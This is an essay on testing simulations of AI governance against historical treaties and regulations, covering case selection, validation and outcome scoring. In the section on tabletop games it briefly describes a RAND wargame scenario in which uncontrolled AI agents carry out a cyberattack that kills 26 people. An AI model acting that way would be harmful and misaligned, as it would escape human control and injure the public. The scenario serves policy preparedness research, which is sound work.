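# Testing Simulations of AI Governance Against Past Treaties and Regulations

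## What it means to test a governance simulation against history

A governance simulation plays actors, rules and events forward in time to produce possible policy outcomes. Some simulations use people playing roles around a table, some use equations, and some use language models to play governments and firms. Analysts use all three kinds to study how rules for artificial intelligence (AI) might develop, a subject with little history of its own. To judge whether a simulation can be trusted, they can start it at a past date, let it run, and compare its output with what governments actually did. Forecasters call this a back-test, or a hindcast.

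Suppose the main result of an analyst's model is that rules for AI will lag behind AI capabilities, and her colleagues doubt it. She reruns the model on three older cases, the Paris Agreement on climate change, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and reports that it gets all three right. Whether her colleagues should believe the result about AI depends on what she counted as right and on how many quite different models would have done as well.

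*AGI Policy Readiness by 2027* (Schwab, 2025) offers a small model of this type. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The paper proposes three archetypes for the years to 2027: Adaptive Governance, in which institutions respond quickly after a crisis; Structural Inertia, in which they lag and fragment; and Bifurcated Governance, in which some regions choose precaution and others competition. It then uses conditional probabilities to estimate how likely policy is to keep pace with the technology. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a serious AI crisis has a probability of 0.5, and policy keeps pace with probability 0.4 after a crisis and 0.1 without one. The overall probability that policy keeps pace is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

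The archetypes are broad enough to describe older cases too, but more than one can fit the same case. The GDPR looks like bifurcation, since Europe chose precaution while the United States passed no general privacy law. It could equally be called inertia, since it replaced a directive from 1995, when few people had used the web. An analyst who chooses the archetype after learning the outcome will always find one that fits.

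### The three regimes

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, institutions and practices that govern one issue. The three regimes in the analyst's test differ in almost every respect.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016. Nearly every state is a party, though the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. Each party must submit a national climate plan every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A committee offers help instead, and the remaining pressure comes from publicity.

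The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It is usually counted as having 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the treaty as supplying the commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as verifying them. The agency's board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

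The GDPR is an EU law, not a treaty, adopted in April 2016 and applied since May 2018. It binds organisations in the member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as well as firms elsewhere that sell to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour. These organisations need a legal basis for handling personal data, must let people see and often delete the data held on them, and must generally report serious breaches within 72 hours. National authorities enforce the law with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

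Writers on AI already use these regimes as analogues for future AI governance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the NPT as one of the clearest historical parallels to governing advanced AI. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, recommends the looser climate model.

### Four kinds of simulation

The oldest technique is the expert scenario, a written account of one course that events might take. CFG, a European think tank, described five for AI. In Plateau, progress slows, and in Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement. The other three fall between these and describe a consolidated market, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. A scenario set contains only a handful of narratives, often without probabilities. CFG also screened policy options against the five scenarios and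 identified twenty for Europe that, in its judgement, perform well in all of them.

In a tabletop game, people play decision-makers and react to a crisis as it unfolds. RAND, an American research organisation, runs Infinite Potential, a large series of these games about AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential*. Ten to sixteen players act as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and work on a problem for two hours, in two turns. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they first face a cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts use the notes to identify the judgements on which decisions depended, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans somebody should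 have written beforehand.

The findings of such a game are mostly conditional. Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to mobilise against it, while players who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's rapid cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found the same pattern in six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. The results may also depend on who plays. One of the four Robot Insurgency groups had eleven current or former officials and no analysts, while another had one official and eleven analysts.

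Formal models use mathematics in place of human players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race to AGI as a series of games, each with defined players, moves and payoffs, and derives the most likely actions in each. Adding accumulating risks such as misuse and proliferation to the games can create conditions for cooperation. In agent-based models, which are also formal, the modeller writes behavioural rules for many actors, lets them interact and observes the resulting pattern. The output is usually a spread of paths over many runs.

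The newest simulations use language-model agents, which are programs like those behind chatbots that receive a role and some documents, then argue or decide in ordinary language. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) trained one agent on the 2019 election manifesto of each of three Flemish parties and had the agents negotiate for four rounds on each of 22 policy topics. The output was the text of a coalition agreement, which the researchers could compare with the one the real parties signed. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is built around comparison with the record and uses a collection of 1,233 laws, bills and other policy instruments. For each policy under test, its system predicts whether the policy passes, which of 34 types of stakeholder it affects, and whether each gains or loses. The system also produces a chain of actions and mechanisms that connects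 the policy to those effects, but the study does not score this chain, which is the part a policy analyst would most like to read.

Fluent text makes this gap easy to miss. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies with such agents, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study in emergency preparedness, adds that the outputs vary from run to run and are hard to validate.

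### Verification, calibration and validation

"Does the model work?" can be a question about verification, calibration or validation. Verification means checking that the procedure does what its designer intended, such as whether the code solves the equations correctly or each agent received the documents meant for it. A model can pass this check even if its theory of politics is badly wrong. Calibration means adjusting a model's unknown settings until its output matches some data. Validation, for a back-test, means comparing the output with data that played no part in building or adjusting the model.

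The last two are easy to confuse in practice. Suppose that the analyst's model has a single adjustable number, the delay between a new technology and binding rules for it. She sets the delay at 25 years because the NPT entered into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb. If she then reports that the model reproduces the NPT, she is only restating her own setting. She could test the same delay against the GDPR, which she did not use to set it, but the result depends on the start date she chooses. The model correctly predicts that the regulation would apply in 2018 if she counts from 1993, when the first popular web browser appeared, but it misses by nearly three decades if she counts from the computerised data banks of the mid-1960s. The start date is therefore a second adjustable number, which was left unrecorded.

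Published work has milder versions of the problem. Van Mulders and colleagues took their 22 topics from the real coalition agreement, so the agents did not have to work out what the parties would bargain about. They also used a model trained on the largest party's manifesto as lead negotiator, because an untrained model had favoured moderate parties in early tests. Both choices are reasonable for a study of bargaining, but they mean that the simulation contained part of the answer, and had been adjusted somewhat in response to earlier output, before the comparison began.

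A much older argument casts doubt on the whole enterprise. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in a stronger sense than programmers do, to mean showing that the model is true. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is independently known to be correct. A groundwater model isn't closed, because its inputs are incomplete and its measurements rest on further assumptions. Oreskes and colleagues expected the same of many economic models. Treaty-making is also very open, since outside events such as elections or wars can affect it at any time.

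A match with the historical record is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it may seem. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel out. The NPT illustrates the first problem. One model might assume that dangerous crises lead to treaties, and produce the NPT six years after the Cuban missile crisis. Another might assume that treaties follow when the leading powers share an interest in keeping others out, and produce the NPT because Washington and Moscow wanted the same text. Both models fit the record of 1968, but they have different implications for AI. The first implies that a bad enough accident would lead to a treaty, while the second implies that it would do so only if the United States and China already wanted one.

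Oreskes and colleagues also describe audits in which hydrologists checked the predictions of groundwater models years after the models had passed their tests. In a review of five such audits, none of the models had predicted the future accurately, though models of this kind often match past data well. The predictions usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed in ways nobody anticipated. Modellers had often split their data in two, tuned the model on the first half and "verified" it on the second. When the second half did not fit, they tuned the model again, so the check became more calibration.

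How much of back-testing survives this? Most of it, I-beams and all, if one gives up the word "verified".

Passing a test never proves a model true, but failing one shows that something in it is wrong, even if the modeller cannot tell which part. Successful tests still provide what Oreskes and colleagues call confirmation, which is a matter of degree and grows with the number and variety of the matches. They also allow comparisons of one model's performance with another's. As they acknowledge, no empirical theory can be proved true, so this limit is no special reason to give up on simulations. Ecologists have also disagreed about validation. Rykiel (1996) found that some considered it essential, some considered it impossible, and others thought that models could only be invalidated.

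### Whether a scenario can fail

Many people who run simulations would reply that they aren't trying to predict anything. After 52 runs of RAND's games, across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, Girven described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". (RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.) A briefing paper from the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* makes the same distinction. On this view, a scenario describes something that could happen, so it isn't wrong just because the event never occurs.

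Advocates of exploratory modelling run a model thousands of times under widely different assumptions, look for policies that do tolerably well in nearly all the runs, and then study the conditions under which those policies fail. They don't treat any single run as a forecast, so a run can't fail by predicting wrongly. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise argues that simulating AI rules is valuable because it reveals unintended consequences and adaptive responses.

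For some exercises the objection is correct. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 2* (2026) describes a diplomacy simulation in Geneva whose deeper purpose was to give players the experience of arguing a position that was not their own. Testing that means checking whether the players negotiate better afterwards, which a rerun of 1968 would not show.

But few simulations stop there. Smith and colleagues justify RAND's games by claiming that US policy on AGI is more likely to evolve through crises than through rules made in advance. We can check that claim against older regimes, where the evidence looks mixed at first sight. The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, whereas the Paris Agreement came out of a scheduled negotiation. Smith and colleagues also plan to judge which policies are best once they have enough runs of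 a scenario, and CFG already makes this kind of claim for its twenty options. If a type of policy, such as a duty to report incidents, helps in every future, it should also have helped in the past. We can check that against the GDPR, which has included a duty to report breaches since 2018.

*Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), a session at the International Telecommunication Union, goes further and presents its wargames as a test of whether a treaty clause or regulation holds under adversarial pressure. One could give such a game the NPT as it stood in 1968 and see whether the players find the withdrawal clause that North Korea invoked in 2003. Players who remember 2003 would spoil the trial, as would language models trained on that history.

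Even scenarios without probabilities can fail as a set, when events take a course that none of them contains. Scenario writers do notice when events depart from their scenarios. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, has one company far ahead in the American race. The same group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were in contention at the start of 2026, and presents a new scenario with two rivals a month behind the leader. But a modeller who generates ten thousand futures will probably include something like the real one, and deserves credit only in proportion to what the ten thousand ruled out.

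Probabilities allow a sharper test, but three cases still provide little evidence. Suppose one model gives each of the three regimes a 25 percent chance of keeping pace with its problem, another gives each a 5 percent chance, the cases are independent, and all three regimes in fact lag. The probability of that result is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, under the first model and 0.95³, or about 86 percent, under the second. The evidence favours the more pessimistic model by a factor of about two, so an analyst who already mildly preferred the other could reasonably remain unpersuaded.

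## Choosing the historical cases

Suppose an analyst tests a simulation on the Paris Agreement, the NPT and the GDPR. Governments adopted all three, and all three remain in force, so a rule that always predicts adoption would get every case right without any theory of politics. The analyst has biased the test unintentionally by choosing regimes she had heard of, since people mostly hear of regimes that exist.

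### Selecting cases by their outcome

Political scientists call choosing cases by the result one wants to explain "selecting on the dependent variable." Geddes (1990) explains the problem with it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. An analyst who studies only countries that grew fast can list what they have in common, but she can't tell whether countries that grew slowly share those traits.

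Geddes's main example was the belief that repressing labour helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had based it on places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept their unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7 percent across the developing world, where the slope was slightly negative. The East Asian figure is more worrying for treaty research, because specialists in the region had ended up with fast-growing countries without selecting for growth. An analyst who picks regimes with good archives may likewise end up with regimes that lasted, since those tend to leave better archives.

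Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory, based on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain social structure. Geddes took Latin American countries with roughly the right structure and looked for lost wars that had cost them territory or brought an invasion. One such defeat, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years, and seven did not. Many people believe that crises produce treaties in much the same way, and cite the Cuban missile crisis and the NPT. Testing that belief requires a list of the crises after which governments signed nothing.

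A study's end date can also bias it. Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two unusually calm years, and concluded that the groups fighting over prices would eventually see that the fight was futile. Figures for the next decade showed no evidence that they had. A back-test of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran that stopped in 2016 would record a working agreement and miss the American withdrawal in 2018.

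Geddes saw value in studies of successes, which can show how something came about and suggest causes, though those causes must then be tested on other cases. The analyst's three regimes can likewise test a simulation that predicts the type of enforcement, provided it takes adoption as given, because the NPT relies on inspectors, the GDPR on fines and Paris on publicity. The three cases lack variation only on whether governments will agree at all.

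### Pairing each success with a failure

The usual remedy is to add a failure for each success, on the same subject if possible. Paris goes with the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, which produced no binding treaty. The NPT goes with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. The GDPR goes with the EU's ePrivacy Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in 2017 and abandoned in 2025. The one-sentence rule now scores three out of six. Coin flips would get all three successes right one time in eight, but all six cases right only one time in 64.

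The designer should not tell the simulation that each pair contains one success. That would leave only eight possible answers, and a guess would again be fully right one time in eight. The order of the cases also matters. The failure came first in the climate and nuclear pairs, so a model built to assume that governments learn from a failed attempt would get both right. The negotiators in Paris also knew what had happened in Copenhagen, so those two cases are not independent, and the six cases provide somewhat less evidence than six independent ones would.

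Researchers have to judge how closely two cases should match. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison afterwards. The Baruch Plan is a rather loose match for the NPT, because one country had the bomb in 1946 and five had it in 1968. The chemical and biological weapons conventions are a closer match, but they differ in verification. The chemical convention provides for inspectors, while major powers blocked a verification protocol for the biological one in 2001, as Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*.

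Failures are harder to find than successes because many were never named. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues proposed studying subjects on which governments had concluded no regulatory agreement, including tactical nuclear weapons, small arms, deforestation and information privacy. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 now covers small arms. For arms control, Kreps's dataset, published as *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, includes every agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that reached these stages.

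A sample of half successes and half failures may not match the real proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulation predicts adoption for 90 percent of the proposals that governments adopted and 30 percent of those they dropped. In the balanced sample, 75 percent of its predictions of adoption are correct. If governments in fact adopt only one proposal in five, the figure falls to 43 percent. Pairs can show whether a simulation distinguishes successes from failures, but researchers need to check its probabilities on a sample with a realistic share of each.

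### A procedure for selecting cases

To avoid choosing favourites, an analyst can write down the reference class, the full set of past cases she considers similar enough to supply a base rate, before looking at any case. Hers might be "agreements proposed since 1945, among three or more states, to restrict a technology with both civilian and military uses". The GDPR needs a separate class, perhaps all EU proposals on digital technology. The EU publishes what happens to its proposals, including those the Commission withdraws. Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, used written criteria of this kind, such as a start date of 1963, to test whether nuclear agreements have a distinctive design that could transfer to AI.

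She then lists the respects in which a case should resemble AI. Five seem hard to do without:

- who holds the technology, states or private firms;
- whether outsiders can see a violation;
- what compliance costs those who must comply;
- how fast the technology changes;
- how many actors have to agree.

The number of parties visibly affects the speed of negotiations. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 percent, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 percent. They add that technology regimes tend to be hard to build when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when firms know far more than governments, and that both are true of AI.

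The difficulty of approval at home is arguably a sixth item. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined why some states sign arms control treaties but never ratify them. It found no statistically significant relationship between the gap from signature to ratification and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether the treaty was bilateral or multilateral. The researchers suspect domestic politics, and point to the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate, but their data cannot test this.

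Raters should not know how the cases ended. A rater who knows that nuclear inspections have mostly worked will probably judge nuclear violations easier to detect than a diplomat did in 1965. One colleague can therefore write short descriptions that stop before the decision and leave out names, and two others can score them separately. This works better for obscure cases than for famous ones. Almost every rater will recognise the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, from its distinction between five nuclear powers and all other countries. Raters can at least report which cases they recognised.

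Finally, she removes any case she used to build the model, draws at random from the rest, and publishes the list before the first run. She can stratify the draw, for example to include both visible and hidden violations, but she can't stratify by every characteristic at once. Five characteristics with two levels each make 32 combinations, so a database of 128 treaties would supply an average of four cases per combination, and some combinations would surely be empty.

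### Structured analogies

Forecasters have tested a structured way of using past cases, though on smaller disputes than these. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people without a set method stop looking once they find one analogy that supports what they already expect. Their method has five steps. An administrator first writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes. The administrator then recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible without yet considering how similar they are. The expert then notes similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which listed outcome the case's own outcome most resembles. Finally, the administrator derives the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand. The study used the outcome of the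 highest-rated case.

Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts. They disguised the past ones where necessary and discarded the answers of experts who recognised them. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telecoms takeover | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
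| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Sports players' pay claim | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| New retail arrangement | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Cross-border water dispute | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average of the eight | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

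Unaided experts barely beat chance. The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but its average advantage drops from about 14 percentage points to about 5 if the pay claim and the water dispute are excluded.

Accuracy in the study was highest, at 60 percent, for experts who could name at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That figure rests on 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict on average. The other 72 forecasts were 39 percent accurate. The more accurate experts may have understood such disputes better regardless of the method, and the study did not assign experts to methods at random. But general experience does not seem to explain the difference, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse with the method than those with fewer. Experts with direct experience will be hard to find for AI governance in any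 case, because few people have taken part in even one negotiation over a dangerous technology.

The rule also did better than the experts when their forecasts contradicted their own analogies. In those 22 cases, 25 percent of the experts' forecasts were right, compared with 45 percent when Green and Armstrong applied the rule to the same analogies. That is some reason for an analyst to choose test cases by her written criteria, even when the resulting list looks odd to her.

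### How researchers choose analogues for AI

Writers on AI governance mostly start with a case that somebody has already proposed. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer picked these four mainly because influential people were already recommending them as models, and also because they differ from one another. The report compares them on security or safety risks, dual use, barriers to entry, and physical assets that governments can control. Nuclear technology has all four characteristics, while encryption has only the first two.

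Vermeer's conclusions depend on what AI turns out to be like. AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets might suit something like the nuclear regime, while AI that poses little risk might suit the looser arrangements of the internet. Genetic engineering may be the better guide for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. The report also covers failures, including American controls on encryption that determined users evaded, and the Chinese scientist who claimed in 2018 to have created the first gene-edited babies. But Vermeer chose the characteristics because one or more of the four cases shared them, so the choice of cases shaped the criteria. That approach is sensible for advising officials who are going to cite the nuclear regime anyway, but it would bias a back-test towards the cases people already favour.

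Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They described a case of non-compliance in each, such as Iran's secret nuclear programme or the Soviet biological weapons that defectors exposed. They concluded that verification is essential, because the nuclear and chemical bodies have strong inspection powers and the biological convention has none. Geddes's objection applies here because governments agreed to all five arrangements and each case involved a violation or an accusation of one, so the set cannot show that violations are rarer where there are inspectors. An opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's programme in 2002.

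### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works compare AI with quite different things, from physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret before the war to the liability rules for nuclear power stations. Back-testing a simulation on the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore tests only one of the cases that "the nuclear analogy" covers.

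Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology. They add that software is hard to detect, changes quickly, and is developed mainly by private firms. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the agreement Hiroshima produced about nuclear weapons. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out practical differences in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector would have to judge what a system can do. They also note that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

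Some of the works in Hatz's review answer by comparing only advanced chips, which are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, to uranium and plutonium. One of them, by Mauricio Baker, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in time. Proponents of the comparison concede that it has limits. Chips emit no radiation, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which nobody can do with a bomb.

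Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without being close. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, identifies failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. It is also useful to know when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons cannot work for AI. This seems right as a defence of reading nuclear history, but it offers little help to an analyst who wants to infer from a simulation's success on the NPT that it will succeed on AI, because that inference requires a close likeness. Hatz's selection may also make the analogy look slightly more useful than it is, because the review left out works that made no recommendations for AI. Its 43 works would therefore not include one by a scholar who searched the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend.

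### Large samples instead of famous cases

An analyst who uses many ordinary treaties can avoid arguing over which analogue is best. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and statistically pooled the results of 82 in a meta-analysis. They searched about 24,000 records and ended up with 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed the planned comparisons, including those by policy field and type of enforcement.

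Hoffman and colleagues found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. They found no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs or security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that outside trade and finance, the only design choice that promised better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

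This finding seems to conflict with the lesson that verification is essential. Both could be true, since an inspector may have to find a violation before a sanction can be imposed. States may also insist on oversight mainly where they trust each other least, which would hide any benefit. The meta-analysis covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the American-Soviet agreements with some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted. "No significant effect" can also mean that too few good studies exist, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. The 53 treaties, out of more than 250,000, are also the ones that somebody found worth measuring, so the sample is again selected for a kind of prominence.

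The other large source is the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of them provide for no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. An analyst who knows only the NPT will therefore tend to overestimate how often weapons treaties provide for inspectors. The choice of reference class also matters a great deal, because a base rate from the 1990s would have misled anyone forecasting the following decade.

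Wan and colleagues explain the change by saying that verification requires mutual trust at a moment of great mutual vulnerability. They may be right, but they based this explanation on periods when states set up verification. Testing it would require examining similar moments when states did not.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied inspection using 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties in the same database. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties among many states, an international body supplies the inspectors 47 percent of the time, and such bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. A simulation in which states always inspect each other would fit nearly all the mechanisms in two-state treaties but miss almost half of those in larger ones. Many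 of the 99 mechanisms come from the same treaty, however, so they are not all independent evidence.

Large databases can still be biased towards success. The Uppsala database records agreements, not proposals, and *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* uses 2,280 environmental treaties that two or more states had concluded. Databases can also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, but note that current UN records show 25.

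The main drawback of a large sample is that it loses detail. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. A database reduces this to a few codes for who inspected and how. It omits why the Soviet Union accepted the inspectors and what the United States gave in return, which a simulation with talking agents is supposed to reproduce. An analyst can still use both kinds of evidence. She can score plain outcomes, such as whether states signed, across the whole sample, then draw about ten cases from it at random and compare the simulated bargaining in those cases with the archives.

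## Deciding which outcomes count and how to measure them

After choosing the cases, the analyst has to decide what would count as a correct prediction for each. A report that "the simulation matched the Paris Agreement" could refer to any of five predictions, each of which needs different evidence to check.

| Prediction | Level | Evidence for Paris | First available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments reach a deal | Output | Adoption by the conference | December 2015 |
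| Certain states join | Output | List of parties | 2016, with later changes |
| The text contains certain rules | Output | The agreement and the decision adopted with it | December 2015 |
| Parties comply | Outcome, in part | National plans and reports | About 2020 |
| The problem shrinks | Impact | Emissions and warming, compared with an estimate for a world without the agreement | After decades, if ever |

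### Output, outcome and impact

Outputs are the rules and institutions that governments create. Outcomes are changes in the behaviour of the people, firms or states that the rules address, and impacts are changes in the underlying problem.

Compliance is only partly an outcome, because a state can comply without changing anything it does. Since the Paris Agreement does not oblige parties to meet their own targets, a country whose emissions rise every year may still be in full compliance. *Intergovernmental Institutions*, by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, describes a long debate about this problem. States readily accept and fulfil "shallow" obligations, which require little adjustment, so a high compliance rate may show only that a treaty's obligations were shallow.

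Regimes tend to do worse on impact than on outcome. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared two databases in which experts rated several dozen regimes, nearly all environmental. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating in the larger database was 0.79 for compliance and 0.63 for improvement in the problem. In the smaller one it was 0.66 for changed behaviour and 0.46 for solving the problem. The treaties that Hoffman and colleagues found mostly ineffective had all succeeded as outputs, since governments had adopted them.

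A simulation can therefore predict a treaty's text correctly and still be wrong about its effects. Predicting the text requires a theory of what governments will sign. Predicting behaviour also requires a theory of budgets, elections and enforcement, and predicting the effect on the climate requires one of the atmosphere and the price of solar panels. The same feature of a treaty can also be related differently to different outcomes. In the larger database, legally binding rules had almost no association with compliance (an average correlation of 0.05 after allowing for one other factor at a time) and a negative one, of −0.27, with the regime's contribution to solving the problem. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that states grow more reluctant to accept binding rules as the rules become more demanding. Even a correct prediction that a treaty will be binding is thus weak evidence that the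 problem will shrink.

The analyst should test her simulation only against the kind of result it claims to predict. A tabletop game that ends with a decision by ministers predicts an output, so it would be unfair to fail it for what later happened to the climate. Her own main result, that rules will lag behind the technology, is harder to classify. Governments kept pace with climate change in 2015 if "keeping pace" means adopting a treaty with nearly universal membership, but not if it means adopting policies that would hold warming to the agreed limits.

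### Turning a treaty into numbers

Adoption is a matter of yes or no, but the content of a treaty is harder to score. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Paris*, who had published forecasts before the conference, divided the negotiations into 13 issues and gave each a scale from 0 to 100. The scale for the legal form of duties to cut emissions shows how this works:

- 0: no binding agreement or binding national targets;
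- 30: a binding agreement without national targets;
- 50: the same, plus a duty to have a non-binding national target;
- 70: the same, plus a duty to measure and report;
- 100: binding national targets as well.

They placed the final agreement at 70 and cited the articles that justified the number. A forecast of 50 would have missed by 20 points.

The distances between outcomes on a scale are a matter of judgement. Sprinz and colleagues assumed that ten points represent the same political difference anywhere on a scale. On climate finance, the step from no new target to an unspecified increase above $100 billion a year is worth 20 points, the same as the step from $200 billion to $300 billion. On the goal for 2100, a qualitative goal with a roadmap stands at 30 and net zero emissions at 80, so a model that predicts one when the other occurs loses 50 points. There is no obvious way to prove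 these distances right, but an analyst can repeat the scoring with other plausible spacings and see whether the same model still does best.

People also have to agree on what the text says. The researchers asked twelve outside experts to score the finished agreement, and six did. On eight of the 13 issues, their scores ranged over more than 20 points. The researchers then scored the agreement twice themselves, got nearly identical results, and used one of the two sets. But some of them had built the models under test, and members of one team may agree for reasons that outsiders don't share. The outsiders' disagreement is probably better evidence of how clear the record is, although an email survey of six people is weak evidence. The text itself may be ambiguous. A member of one large delegation told the researchers that delegates spent much of the next conference, in May 2016, working out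 what Paris had decided.

Differences of this size can change which model appears more accurate. On "loss and damage", meaning harm from climate change that countries cannot avoid by adapting, one bargaining model had predicted a score of 10 and another 45. The researchers scored the agreement at 30, the value for a separate chapter with little substance, so the second model was closer, with an error of 15 points compared with 20 for the first. A stricter reader might have scored it at 20, the value for a mere reference to an existing body. The first model would then have been closer, with an error of 10 points compared with 25 for the second.

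The usual safeguard is a codebook, a document that lists each question, the permitted answers and the rules for choosing between them. Two coders apply it independently. The larger database that Breitmeier and colleagues used covers 92 parts of regimes, and two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, coded 80 of them separately. (The database counts each expert's coding as a case, so its 172 cases are fewer than they seem.)

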